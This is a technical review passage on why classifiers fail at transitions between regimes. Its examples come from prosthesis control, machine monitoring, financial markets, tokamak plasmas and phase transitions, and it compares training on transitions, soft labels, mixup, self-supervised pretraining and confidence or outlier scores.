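Some failures that begin at a transition have little to do with the transition itself. A classifier may fail because the new regime was rare or absent in its training data, and the errors then continue for as long as that regime lasts.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies this problem for markets that alternate between calm and crisis. Each day belongs to one of the two regimes, and a model's error rate may differ between them. If the share of crisis days changes after training, the overall error rate changes too:

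error in use − error on the training mix = (crisis share in use − crisis share in training) × (error in crisis − error in calm)

Suppose a model that predicts whether prices will rise or fall is wrong on 45% of calm days and 52% of crisis days. If crisis days increase from 10% of the training period to 40% of the next, the error rate rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 percentage points. The formula has no term for days between the regimes. If the training data include no crisis days, the crisis is a new regime, and Poudel proves that in the worst case no amount of calm data removes the extra error.

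Poudel tested the theory on 25 years of prices from ten stock indices. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly. A penalty based on the formula had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual change in error, but only when Poudel calculated it using the share of crisis days that later occurred. With an estimate from the training period alone, the correlation was 0.08, because it was hard to predict when a crisis would come.

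By contrast, a hand that goes from a grip to an open position ends up in a regime that the classifier knows, so the classifier's errors should stop soon after the last transitional window. A gearbox may produce much the same vibration in either case. If it slows from 2,000 to 1,500 turns a minute, it passes through 1,750 for a moment, but if the operator leaves it at 1,750 for an hour, that speed is a new regime. The two cases differ in how long the classifier remains unreliable and in whether someone should collect data at that speed as a separate condition.

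Markets may have transitional inputs as well. Poudel used two quantities to identify the regimes, one of which is the volatility over the previous twenty days. For weeks after a sudden crash, those twenty days include both calm and crisis, so they are effectively a mixed window. The theory assigns each day in those weeks to one regime or the other.

### What the errors cost

When a classifier controls an arm prosthesis, its errors can cause unintended movements. According to Robertson, Englehart and Scheme, in *Understanding Errors in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*, users often have to correct these movements, which is frustrating and can discourage them from using the device. They had 24 people steer a cursor to targets with muscle signals and sorted the errors that occurred. In one type, called bounceback, the cursor made an unintended movement while the user was trying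 to stop. This error occurs on the return to rest, where most of the classifiers that Raghu and colleagues tested also did badly. In another type, the user overshot the target, possibly because the classifier was slow to leave the old class.

Corrections also create new transitions. Suppose that a share *q* of all transitions causes an error that the user corrects, and that each correction takes two further transitions, one into the correcting movement and one out of it. Each intended transition then leads on average to

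1 + 2*q* + (2*q*)² + … = 1/(1 − 2*q*)

transitions in total. With *q* at 10% this is 1.25, and with *q* at 30% it is 2.5. Real users ignore small errors and learn to avoid some of the others, so the formula probably overstates the effect. It does suggest why a moderate error rate can make a device feel out of control.

Someone wearing a leg prosthesis may have no time to correct a classifier's error. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* points out that errors in transitions can be especially destabilising, for instance at the top of a staircase. According to the review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, the effects range from slightly unhelpful assistance to a catastrophic loss of balance. The review suggests that this danger is why many commercial devices have the user switch modes by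 hand, which means the wearer must think about the device before every staircase.

Many errors do no such harm. Another review, *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, reports that classifiers most often confuse ramps with level ground. These modes are similar enough that using the wrong one is often tolerable. The review also describes experiments in which only some errors disturbed the user's balance, depending on when in the stride they occurred and how much they changed the work done by the knee.

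Delay is also harmless up to a point. *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* describes an experiment in which researchers switched the mode of a powered knee at preset times while five able-bodied people and two amputees changed from one kind of walking to another. The switch was safe and smooth if it happened within a certain window of time. A classifier can therefore recognize a transition later than its labeled time and still switch the knee safely. An error rate alone is a poor measure of the risk of a fall, and the errors that Ahkami and colleagues recorded had no physical consequences because their participants wore passive legs that did not respond to the classifier.

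In monitoring, the typical consequence is a false alarm. If a gearbox changes speed 100 times a day and its classifier reports a nonexistent fault at one change in 200, there will be one false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. If the gearbox breaks once a year, an operator who has learned to ignore the alarm will probably ignore the real one too. Han and colleagues measured cumulative accuracy, which doesn't separate false alarms from missed or misnamed faults, even though these errors have very different consequences.

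When a classifier's output is only recorded, an error hurts nobody at the time but can mislead whoever reads the record later. Xiao and Menon wanted therapists to see at which step of the drinking exercise a patient fails. A false "elbow at 90 degrees" between grasping the cup and lifting it could make it look as if the patient had let go and started again.

Wrong boundaries matter most when the transition itself is of interest. Nikookar and colleagues suggest that how a person moves between states may be the most informative part of an activity. For example, Lamsal and colleagues used taking more than 15 seconds to stand up from a chair five times as one criterion for identifying weak muscles. If a program measured this and placed the start a quarter of a second too early and the end a quarter of a second too late, someone who took 14.6 seconds would appear to take 15.1 and would wrongly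 meet the criterion. A constant delay would not change the measured time, because it would shift the start and the end equally.

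## Does training on transitions remove the failure?

Several of the systems described so far, including those of Betthauser and colleagues and of Lamsal and colleagues, were trained on transitions and still did worse near them. Training on transitions therefore doesn't completely remove the failure, but we can't tell from these studies how much it helps. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes only the training examples and keeps the classifier and the test recordings the same.

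### The same classifiers with more of each contraction

*Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* (Lorrain, Jiang and Farina, 2011) came close to such an experiment. Eight able-bodied people performed eight hand and wrist movements, and rest was a ninth class. Each contraction took ten seconds, with three to move from rest to the target position, four to hold it and three to return. Every participant made 54 contractions in three sessions. Lorrain and colleagues trained on two sessions and tested on the third, rotating the test session.

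Testing always used whole contractions. Four training sets contained the four-second hold, either alone or with one, two or three seconds added at each end. A fifth contained every window in which muscle activity exceeded a threshold based on the resting level.

They tried LDA and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM). A one-versus-one SVM separates each pair of classes and takes a vote, while a one-versus-rest SVM separates each class from all the others. Each classifier used either simple time-domain features or wavelet features, which describe how the signal divides into slower and faster components. The table gives the average error rates in percent.

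| Training interval | LDA, time-domain | LDA, wavelet | One-versus-one, time-domain | One-versus-one, wavelet | One-versus-rest, time-domain | One-versus-rest, wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold only (4 s) | 11.9 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| 6 s | 8.8 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| 8 s | 8.0 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 41.3 | 23.9 |
| Whole contraction (10 s) | 8.0 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 44.4 | 23.6 |
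| Above threshold | 7.9 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 21.5 | 20.2 |

Training on the whole contraction cut the error by about a third for LDA with time-domain features and by 43% for the one-versus-one SVM with wavelet features. For both, training only on the hold was significantly worse than all four alternatives. More than three quarters of the improvement came from adding the first extra second at each end of the hold, when the muscles were already close to the held level.

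Transitions into or out of a contraction made up about 53% of the test, far more than in most real streams. If all the avoided errors occurred during these transitions, the error rate within them dropped by roughly 7 percentage points for LDA and 9 for the SVM. In a stream with 5% transitions, the same improvement would lower the overall error rate by less than half a percentage point.

The one-versus-rest SVM's error rose from 12.3% to 44.4% on time-domain features. Lorrain and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since each boundary separates one class from eight others. Imbalance can't be the full explanation, because the ratio is one to eight even when training uses only the hold. The one-versus-one SVM has no such imbalance, yet its error also rose, from 9.8% to 16.4%, when the training interval grew from eight seconds to ten.

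Conflicting labels may be part of the cause. Every contraction starts and ends near rest, so if each window is labeled with its movement, the whole-contraction training set contains nearly identical windows with many different labels. The threshold version leaves out most of those windows, and the one-versus-one SVM's error with it was only 9.2%. However, the one-versus-rest SVM's error remained above 20% with the threshold, so conflicting labels don't fully explain its failure.

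Part of the gain could come from having more training data, because the whole contraction provides two and a half times as many training windows as the hold, though extra windows from a steady hold would probably add little. The experiment also included only transitions between rest and one movement, which make up 16 of the 72 ordered transitions between nine classes. Lorrain and colleagues considered it impractical to record the other 56 in a clinic.

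### Why a higher offline error can go with better control

In *A Real-Time Pattern Recognition Based Myoelectric Control Usability Study*, Hargrove, Losier and colleagues (2007) had people move virtual clothespins with their muscle signals. Their results suggest that including the transient part of contractions in training may reduce classification accuracy but improve real-time performance.

Changing the training recordings usually changes the offline test too, so a classifier can look worse offline even if it makes fewer errors than another on the same data. Suppose a classifier trained on holds has an error of 5% on holds and 25% on ramps, while one trained on ramp recordings has 7% and 12%. If half of each ramp recording is a hold, a developer who tests each classifier on recordings like its own training set will report 5% for the first and 9.5% for the second. On the ramp recordings,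 however, the first would have an error of 15%. Lorrain and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same test for every training set.

In the example, the ramp-trained classifier is also slightly worse on holds. This can happen in practice because an LDA classifier trained on weak as well as strong contractions estimates a wider spread for its classes. A user may accept a few more errors while holding a grip if the hand starts moving correctly.

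Ramps also include weak contractions, which users hold on purpose when they want a prosthesis to move slowly. In *Training Strategies for Mitigating the Effect of Proportional Control on Classification*, Scheme and Englehart (2013) studied training for prostheses whose speed follows the strength of the contraction. Raghu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that training should include the dynamics of contractions. Any benefit from training on ramps may therefore come partly from better recognition of weak but steady contractions. One could check this by training on holds at several strengths, without the movement between them.

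### From ramps to all 42 transitions

*Self-Supervised Learning via VICReg Enables Training of EMG Pattern Recognition* (Tallam Puranam Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme, 2024) is by the same team that compared six classifiers on transitions. They used recordings from 43 people. Each person had made five sets of ramps and six continuous passes through all 42 transitions between seven classes. The team trained both LDA and an LSTM, a network with an internal memory, on each type of data.

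The LSTM did worse than LDA when trained on ramps alone, but when the training data were continuous recordings, models that use the order of the windows did better than those that don't. The team suspects that the ramps contained too little variety over time, so the LSTM overfitted to their particular course.

A live test gives a better idea of the practical effect. Tallam Puranam Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2024) had 20 people steer a cursor to targets with controllers trained in different ways. Training on continuous data did not significantly improve LDA. The LSTM did better than ramp-trained LDA, and an LSTM with self-supervised pretraining, explained below, did best.

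The recorded transitions may not explain all of this improvement. The continuous training set lasted 774 seconds per person and the ramps only 105, and the team tested significance only against ramp-trained LDA. The best LSTM differed from ramp-trained LDA in the model, the kind of data and the amount of data. When the model stayed the same, LDA showed no significant gain from training on the continuous set instead of the ramps. Cutting the continuous recordings to 105 seconds, or recording 774 seconds of ramps, would give a fairer test.

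Lorrain and colleagues did find an improvement for LDA, but their baseline was trained on holds alone. Together, the results suggest that LDA benefits from examples of leaving and returning to rest, and that adding direct changes between movements helps little more. This would make sense, because LDA classifies each window separately, while an LSTM can use what came before.

### Which label should a transition get?

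The simplest way to label a recorded transition is to pick a moment and give everything before it the old class and everything after it the new one. This assumes that one class becomes the other at a single point on the path. For the offline study, Tallam Puranam Raghu and colleagues put the switch at the start of the movement, which they detected with a camera-based hand tracker. They hoped the classifier would then change class quickly.

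The early switch requires the classifier to identify the next class as soon as a grip starts to loosen, when the muscle signal may not yet show where the hand is going. If all six other classes are equally likely to follow, no classifier can be right more than a sixth of the time until the signals diverge, even if it also uses earlier windows. Labelling those windows "grip" would make them easy to classify, but it would also train the controller to hold on longer. Which label is better depends on whether a slow release or an erratic one does more harm.

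Developers have an established rule for labeling the parts of a ramp near rest. They measure the mean and standard deviation of the signal level at rest, then relabel any window as "no movement" if its level is below the mean plus three standard deviations. This removes many of the contradictory labels that may have hurt the SVMs above. The rule works because the signal is weak at rest, so it has no equivalent for a change from one grip to another.

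With soft labels, nobody has to choose the exact moment when one class becomes the other. A window might be labelled 70% grip and 30% open hand, and training then pushes the classifier's probabilities towards those values. If the change is abrupt, the label can be the share of the window recorded before and after it. If the movement is gradual, someone has to assume how quickly one class gives way to the other, for example in proportion to a joint's angle. A soft label also assumes that the hand is partly in both states, which may be wrong if it passes through a posture that belongs to neither.

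A controller still has to use the soft outputs to move the device. If the classifier outputs 50% grip and 50% open hand, the motors can't do half of each, so the method moves the difficult choice from the labels to the control rule.

### Transitions as classes of their own

Developers can also give each transition its own class, as in the milling system, which has four states and three transition events. This assumes that each transition has a recognisable pattern and that the system completes the change once it has begun. *K* regimes have *K*(*K* − 1) possible transitions between them, so a full set has *K*² classes, or 49 for a seven-class prosthesis.

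Walking needs far fewer transitions. In *Motion Intent Recognition in Intelligent Lower Limb Prosthesis*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) used five walking modes: level ground, stairs up and down, and ramps up and down. They recorded only the eight transitions that start or end on level ground, which gave 13 classes instead of the 25 needed to cover every transition. Ten able-bodied people and one amputee wore motion sensors on the thigh, shank and foot. The amputee wore them on the intact leg.

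The classifier was 97.3% accurate for the able-bodied group and 90.3% accurate for the amputee when choosing among all 13 classes. When choosing among only the eight transitions, it was 98.9% and 91.2% accurate. It made no errors for the amputee among the five steady modes, so his transitions remained harder to classify. Sheng and colleagues suggest this was because he adjusted the order of his steps when the terrain changed.

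These results come from isolated steps. Each window began when the toe left the ground and lasted about half a second. For a transition, the window began at the start of the step that crossed from one terrain to the next. A classifier in daily use would also receive steps that fit none of the 13 patterns, such as one that the wearer breaks off halfway.

Grouping all transitions into a single "unknown" class would require much less data per class. However, this assumes that the 42 transitions of a prosthesis user share something that the regimes lack. They may not, because a hand half-open on its way to a grip can give signals unlike those of a turning wrist. A transition that looks like a third regime would also overlap with that regime's examples, so the classifier would either miss the transition or reject some genuine examples of the regime.

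In *Classification of Transient Myoelectric Signals for the Control of Multi-Grasp Hand Prostheses*, Kanitz, Cipriani and Edin (2018) trained a classifier on only the start of each contraction instead of the usual steady portion. When muscle activity crosses a threshold, their program classifies the next stretch of signal, at most 300 milliseconds long, and keeps that choice for the whole movement. The steady signal that follows only sets how far the hand opens or closes.

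The method was developed with eight able-bodied people and two amputees, who performed four hand movements in nine arm positions. One of the amputees then used it to control a real prosthesis. Because the controller classifies each movement only once, its output can't flicker during the movement, but a wrong classification lasts until the user starts again. The design also relies on each movement having a clear beginning, which is less certain when someone goes straight from one grip to another.

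### Making transitions artificially

When nobody has recorded the transitions, developers can create substitutes from steady recordings. Mixup, the averaging technique introduced earlier, combines two training examples *x*₁ and *x*₂ and their labels *y*₁ and *y*₂ in the same proportion:

*x* = *λx*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*x*₂, *y* = *λy*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*y*₂

Here *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Used this way, mixup assumes that the path between two classes is a straight line and that the correct label changes evenly along it.

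Averaging the features of a grip window and an open-hand window imitates a mixed window fairly well if each feature is itself an average over the window's readings. Averaging the raw muscle signals does not, because two unrelated signals of equal strength partly cancel. Their average has half the variance of either signal, so its typical size is about 29% smaller. The result looks like a weak contraction, which real transitions need not contain.

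Joining steady recordings end to end, as in the test for unfamiliarity described earlier, preserves the signal's strength but leaves out gradual movement, early muscle activity and overshoot. Both methods take little work, since seven classes form only 21 pairs and the program can join each pair in either order. Neither method can add details of the real path that are missing from the steady recordings.

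Training on artificial mixtures can also cause errors. In the earlier example with three classes at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 2), averages of the first two classes often fall near (3, 0), where some real examples of the third class also lie. Training on these averages makes the classifier less likely to mistake a transition for the third class, but it also makes the classifier miss some real examples of that class. Bouniot and colleagues' lower bound on wrong mixup labels concerns a related danger.

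### Learning from recordings without labels

Self-supervised training starts from continuous recordings and postpones the labels. The method that Tallam Puranam Raghu and colleagues used is called VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization. It makes two altered copies of each stretch of data, passes both through the same network, and adjusts the network to reduce three penalties:

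- The invariance penalty is the average squared distance between the network's outputs for the two copies, so it favours similar outputs for similar inputs.
- The variance penalty applies when an output varies too little across the examples. Without it, the network could satisfy the invariance penalty by giving the same answer to everything.
- The covariance penalty applies when two outputs rise and fall together, which discourages the network from recording the same information twice.

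The team made the copies by shifting the data in time by up to four steps either way, slightly changing the size of each feature, and adding noise. They then froze the network and trained one simple layer on top of it with the ordinary labels.

Each step of the time shift was 13.5 milliseconds, so two copies could be up to 108 milliseconds apart, and training treated them as examples of the same thing. That is reasonable while a hand slowly opens, but during a very fast change the two copies can come from largely different parts of the transition.

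The method still needs labels, because the last layer learns from them where one class ends and the next begins. But most of the network no longer has to fit labels that may be arbitrary. This could explain why the pretrained version did best, although the random changes to the data may also have helped.

*A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography* (2026) describes two attempts to improve gesture recognition across users by pretraining on muscle signals, neither of which raised accuracy. In one, the network had to fill in hidden parts of the raw signal, but it learned only to predict each channel's average, because individual readings are close to random. In the other, it predicted the signal's strength over short stretches and did learn something, but this made no difference to the final result. Both attempts concerned new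 users, not transitions, and used different training tasks from VICReg, but they are a reason not to expect a gain just from using unlabelled data.

### Estimating the mixture instead

In *TRACE*, Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026) replaced transition data with an explicit assumption about how regimes mix. They simulated systems with eight hidden variables and five regimes, which they call domains. Each regime has its own table of numbers that describes how the variables at one moment affect those at the next. They assumed that the table during a transition is a weighted average of the tables for the pure regimes, and the task is to recover the weights over time.

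Fan and colleagues trained a gating network, which outputs a weight for each regime, only on pure regimes. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.990 with the true weights on data like its training set. The correlation fell to 0.313 on transitions that passed through three regimes, which were not in its training data. They conclude that the network had overfitted to pure inputs.

Their alternative keeps the same learned description of the data but calculates the weights geometrically. It first finds the average position *μ* of each regime in that description. For a new input at position *z*, it looks for the weights *α* that make this distance as small as possible:

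‖*z* − *μ*₀ − ∑ *α*ₖ(*μ*ₖ − *μ*₀)‖²

The sum runs over all regimes except the baseline, regime 0, which gets the remaining weight. The method then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to one, and averages them over neighbouring moments. With this projection, the correlation on the unseen transitions rose to 0.945.

The three-class example shows why the calculation can succeed where a classifier fails. At (3, 0), halfway between A and B, the classifier gave the third class, C, a probability of 86%. The projection finds which mixture of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 2) gives (3, 0), and returns half A, half B and no C. But if the real path bends and passes through (3, 1), the same calculation returns a quarter A, a quarter B and half C, even though the system never entered C.

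The simulated transitions were built to follow the assumed averaging rule exactly. To check the rule on other data, Fan and colleagues propose testing whether the distances left over after the projection are larger during transitions than inside regimes. When they added an influence between two variables only in the middle of a transition, the test detected it. None of their own datasets failed the test, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rule holds for those datasets.

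On motion-capture recordings of people who went from walking to running, the average correlation was 0.856, measured against hip speed because there were no true weights to compare with. In one of these trials, a method that assumes abrupt switches produced five false changes. For turning vehicles, the correlation was 0.960, but simply tracking the centre of the vehicle already gave 0.911.

Smoothing may also account for some of the gain. In a harder simulated test with five regimes in oscillating proportions, the correlation was 0.890 with averaging and 0.575 without it. The average includes five future steps, so a live system would have to wait for them or leave them out. The method also can't recover a regime it wasn't trained on. When Fan and colleagues trained on only three of the five regimes and tested on trajectories that involved the missing ones, the correlation was 0.244.

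### Cost, speed and missing answers

The time needed to record every transition grows quickly with the number of classes. In the study with 43 people, the six continuous passes took each participant almost 13 minutes, compared with under two minutes for the ramps. With 14 classes instead of seven, six passes at the same pace would take about 55 minutes. Tallam Puranam Raghu and colleagues hope that models trained on many other people will reduce how much each new user has to record. That might work well for healthy forearms, but amputees' remaining muscles differ more from person to person.

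Even a complete set of transitions covers only the speeds at which people performed them. In the experiment by Lorrain and colleagues, a rise took three seconds, so a 125-millisecond window covered about 4% of it and the signal hardly changed within the window. If a user closes the hand in 0.3 seconds, the same window covers 42% of the movement. Slow ramps give a classifier examples of weak contractions but not of windows in which the signal climbs steeply. The training data also usually lack movements that the user stops or reverses halfway, because prompted recordings normally run to completion.

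More data can fill these gaps one by one, as long as the missing inputs have a correct label. When they don't, training can only teach the classifier a labeling convention. If the test labels follow the same convention, the measured error will fall, even though a hand hovering between two grips is as hard to interpret as before.

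## Can confidence scores or outlier detectors recognise an input between regimes?

Recording transitions is expensive, so developers often leave the classifier as it is and add a score meant to flag unreliable outputs. Most such scores measure either whether the classifier rates several classes as similarly likely or whether the input differs from the training data. An input between regimes may meet either condition, both or neither.

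### What each score measures

Entropy, the measure of how widely a classifier spreads its probability, concerns competition between classes. So does the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities:

margin(*x*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Entropy and margin always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are seven. If two classes share the probability equally, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. If one class has 40% and the other six have 10% each, the margin is 0.3 and the entropy is 2.5 bits. The second input is more uncertain by entropy, but the first is more uncertain by margin. A transition usually involves two classes, so the margin suits it slightly better.

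Both scores come from a single classifier. An ensemble is a group of classifiers that differ in their training data, their inputs or their design, and it offers a further score, the disagreement among its *M* members:

disagreement(*x*) = *H*(average of the members' probabilities) − average of *H*(each member's probabilities)

Here *H* is the entropy. If two members both give 50% to grip and 50% to open hand, their disagreement is 0. If one gives 99% to grip and the other gives 99% to open hand, their average is still 50% each, but their disagreement is 0.92 bits. High disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine the answer, which is closer to the input being unfamiliar than to it being ambiguous.

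The method works only if the members' predictions differ in the gap between regimes. In the earlier example with means at ±3, two classifiers with boundaries at −0.5 and +0.5 disagree strongly at the midpoint. But ten LDA classifiers, each trained on its own 500 examples per regime, would all put the boundary within a few hundredths of zero, so they would hardly disagree anywhere in the gap.

The Mahalanobis distance measures unfamiliarity directly. It is the distance from the input to the nearest class mean, counted in standard deviations and corrected for correlations between features:

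distance(*x*) = min over classes *c* of √((*x* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*_c))

where *μ*_c is the mean of class *c* and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The energy score is meant to measure unfamiliarity too, but uses the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

energy(*x*) = −ln ∑ e^(*s*_c)

A high energy is meant to indicate an unfamiliar input. Lowering every class score by ten raises the energy by ten but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Whether this sensitivity to the overall level of the scores helps detect unfamiliar inputs depends on how the classifier forms its scores, because ordinary training optimises the probabilities without constraining that level.

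### Entropy and distance on the same path

The table shows entropy and distance for the example with regimes A and B at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Input *x* | Position | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | midpoint | 50% | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | between the regimes | 95.3% | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | between the regimes | 99.2% | 0.07 | 2.2 |
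| 3 | mean of B | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 6 | overshoot beyond B | almost 100% | 0.00 | 3.0 |

Suppose one rule flags an input when the classifier's output has an entropy above 0.29 bits, meaning its confidence is below 95%, and another flags inputs more than two standard deviations from both means. The distance rule flags an input at *x* = 0.8, but the entropy rule doesn't, even though only 1.4% of B's values are that low. The distance rule flags a third of the path between the means, compared with 16% for the entropy rule.

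However, this comparison makes the distance rule look better than it is, because that rule also flags 4.6% of ordinary inputs, against 0.6% for entropy. If both rules are set to flag 1% of ordinary inputs, entropy covers 23% of the path and distance only 14%. Half of the distance rule's false alarms fall on the outer sides of the regimes, where no transition between A and B passes. Entropy can therefore detect some inputs between the regimes in this example, but the developer has to set the limit at a confidence of 98.3%, which would not normally suggest doubt. With means at ±5, the same rule would need a limit of about 0.9999999999975, and no real classifier's probabilities are accurate to that many decimal places.

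No entropy threshold can detect the overshoot at *x* = 6, because the classifier is even more confident there than at B's mean. Energy may detect it, depending on the class scores behind the probabilities. Scores of 3*x* − 4.5 and −3*x* − 4.5 give the same probabilities as scores equal to minus half the squared distance from each mean. With the first pair, the energy falls from −4.5 at B's mean to −13.5 at the overshoot, so the overshoot appears more familiar than a typical grip. With the second pair, it rises from 0 to 4.5, so the overshoot appears less familiar.

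Distance is less effective at detecting windows between regimes when there are many features. Suppose the two regimes are still six standard deviations apart, but each window has 32 uncorrelated features, as many as Raghu and colleagues used. Inside a regime, chance alone makes the squared distance average 32, and a rule that flags 1% of ordinary windows has to allow values up to 53.5. Windows scattered around the midpoint average about 36, so the rule flags only about 3% of them, while the entropy rule with the same false-alarm rate flags half. Distance does better when the transition changes some feature drastically, as in the earlier example where a mixed window had five times the usual variance.

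Both scores miss some transitional inputs. In the earlier example with three classes, a system moving from A to B can pass so close to the third class that the input looks both familiar and unambiguous. They also miss errors caused by delay, because a window that still holds mostly old data looks like the old regime.

### Is any detector best across settings?

Dozens of other scores exist, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared many of them on images in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and adapted a vision transformer that others had already trained on a large image collection. Each network learned to classify images from one of four collections and was then tested on images from other collections, grouped as near, middle or far by how much they resembled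 the training images.

No score was best in every case. For the convolutional network, energy and the highest raw class score worked well on images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the learned features worked better on more distant ones. For the transformer, two scores were more consistent. One was based on gradients (how strongly the network's internal numbers would have to change), and the other on how poorly the features could be reconstructed from a compressed version. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how sophisticated the score is.

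They tested the detection of ordinary mistakes separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When they measured how well a score detected unfamiliar images, they left out familiar images that the network had misclassified, so catching those did not improve the score's result. Simple scores computed from the softmax probabilities were best at detecting ordinary mistakes with both networks. That result supports using a confidence threshold to catch errors where regimes overlap, but it provides little evidence about inputs in an empty gap between regimes.

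The benchmark contains no transitions, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their results may not carry over to changes that unfold in time. Detecting a picture from a different collection is also a different problem from detecting a window that mixes two familiar patterns. They didn't measure computing time. Monte Carlo dropout, one method they tested, imitates an ensemble by running the same network 50 times with different parts switched off. To make one decision every 16 milliseconds, the network would have to finish each run in about a third of a millisecond. In their tests, the method helped when there were many classes but not when there were ten, which is closer to the number in a prosthesis.

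### An ensemble that watches fusion plasma

*Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (Poels, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble on real transitions in tokamak plasmas. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The plasma usually starts in L-mode, a state that holds energy poorly, and operators try to bring it into H-mode, which holds energy better. Around the change, the plasma often oscillates rapidly, and physicists classify this behaviour separately as dithering.

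One expert labelled 302 experiments from the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. They total about 452 seconds, including 24 seconds (5%) of dithering. The training data included transitions, so these are not steady-state classifiers. Poels and colleagues also gave some of their models extra examples from around the transitions.

The ensemble has 52 members. Half are neural networks that use the recent history of the signals, and half are sets of decision trees that use the signals from a single moment. The members also receive different signals, such as light emission, density or magnetic measurements, so a broken sensor affects only some of them. Each member averages four models trained on different parts of the data and adjusted on separate recordings, so that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The ensemble outputs a weighted average of all members' probabilities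 and uses the highest value as its confidence. This value can be low because the members disagree or because each has low confidence, and the value alone doesn't show which.

On 34 test experiments, the confidence differed from the actual accuracy by only a few percentage points on average. Poels and colleagues could discard roughly the least confident quarter of all moments and label the rest with little or no error. But accuracy dropped sharply within 5 milliseconds of a transition, and dropped most for the decision trees on their own. Good average calibration is weak evidence that the confidence is reliable in those milliseconds, because most predictions fall in long, stable stretches and have a confidence of 93% to 97%.

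The ensemble's confidence often fell where it missed a brief change. In the experiment with the worst result, confidence was low for much of the mislabelled stretch, but in another, the ensemble labelled a period of dithering as L-mode with only slightly reduced confidence.

Confidence also behaved differently depending on the direction of the change. Poels and colleagues lined up nine changes from L-mode to H-mode and nine changes back. When the plasma entered H-mode, confidence behaved as if the change were gradual and was high again soon afterwards. When it returned to L-mode, confidence stayed high until the change and was low afterwards. The researchers suggest that operators usually control the change to H-mode, while the return can be sudden. A live system might give less warning than these curves show, because the neural networks could use up to 10 milliseconds of later data.

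Poels and colleagues regard the timing of transitions as their method's main weakness. They propose using the ensemble to find the main phases, then a second, specialised model to search around each change for its exact time. This division makes sense because averaging many models works well in a stable phase but blurs the time of a transition when the models disagree by a few milliseconds. However, some of the drop in performance at transitions may come from the labels. The expert marked states to a tenth of a millisecond, far more precisely than a gradual change allows, and a second model trained on the same labels would learn the expert's convention along with the physics.

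### Using doubt to locate a boundary

Physicists have used a classifier's uncertainty to locate the boundary between two phases of matter. They train a network to distinguish the phases, run it on data from in between, and take the point where its two outputs are equal as the boundary.

The standard test case is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbours tend to align and heat disturbs them, so most magnets point the same way only below a critical temperature. In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained a network on square grids and then tested it on triangular grids, which have a different critical temperature. The network's outputs for the aligned and disordered states crossed at a temperature of 3.636, compared with the exact critical value of 3.641. For the square grid, *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning*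 (2023) extrapolates the crossing to an infinitely large grid and gets 2.266, compared with an exact 2.269.

Carrasquilla and Melko trained their Ising network on a broad range of temperatures on both sides of the critical one, so its success doesn't show what happens when training data near the transition is missing. Ni, Tang and colleagues tested that case in *Machine learning dynamical phase transitions in complex networks* (2019). They simulated a disease in a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each. The disease dies out when the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate is below about 0.105, and persists when the ratio is higher. When they removed the training data around this threshold, the classifier's output still crossed 0.5 near the threshold, as long as the gap in the data was centred on it. When they shifted the gap, the crossing moved with it.

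The crossing therefore depends partly on where the developer stopped collecting data. *Comments on the minimal training set for CNN* (2025) lists as a related drawback that physicists must know roughly where the critical point is before they can train the network. Making the gap in the training data very small doesn't solve the problem either, because according to *Absorbing phase transition with a continuously varying exponent* (2020), the crossing is no longer the critical point if the gap is too narrow to contain it.

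A more surprising error comes from the classifier being too good. Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, worked out what a perfect classifier would output if its training data came only from the two ends of the range, I and II:

output(*x*) = *P*_I(*x*) / (*P*_I(*x*) + *P*_II(*x*))

where *P*_I and *P*_II are the probabilities of drawing the input *x* in each region. This is the same ratio of fits that makes the one-dimensional classifier so confident in the gap.

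Suppose region I is the Ising model at zero temperature, where all magnets point the same way. A sample with even one magnet pointing the wrong way cannot have come from region I, so the perfect classifier assigns it to the hot phase. A rough calculation from the energy needed to flip one magnet suggests that, on a 60 by 60 grid, about half of all samples contain such a magnet at a temperature of only 0.94. The classifier's output therefore crosses 0.5 far below the true boundary at 2.27, and the error grows with the size of the grid. Arnold and Schäfer found that small networks, or large ones whose training they restricted or stopped early, located the boundary correctly. These networks couldn't use the single wrong magnet and had to rely on how strongly the magnets align overall.

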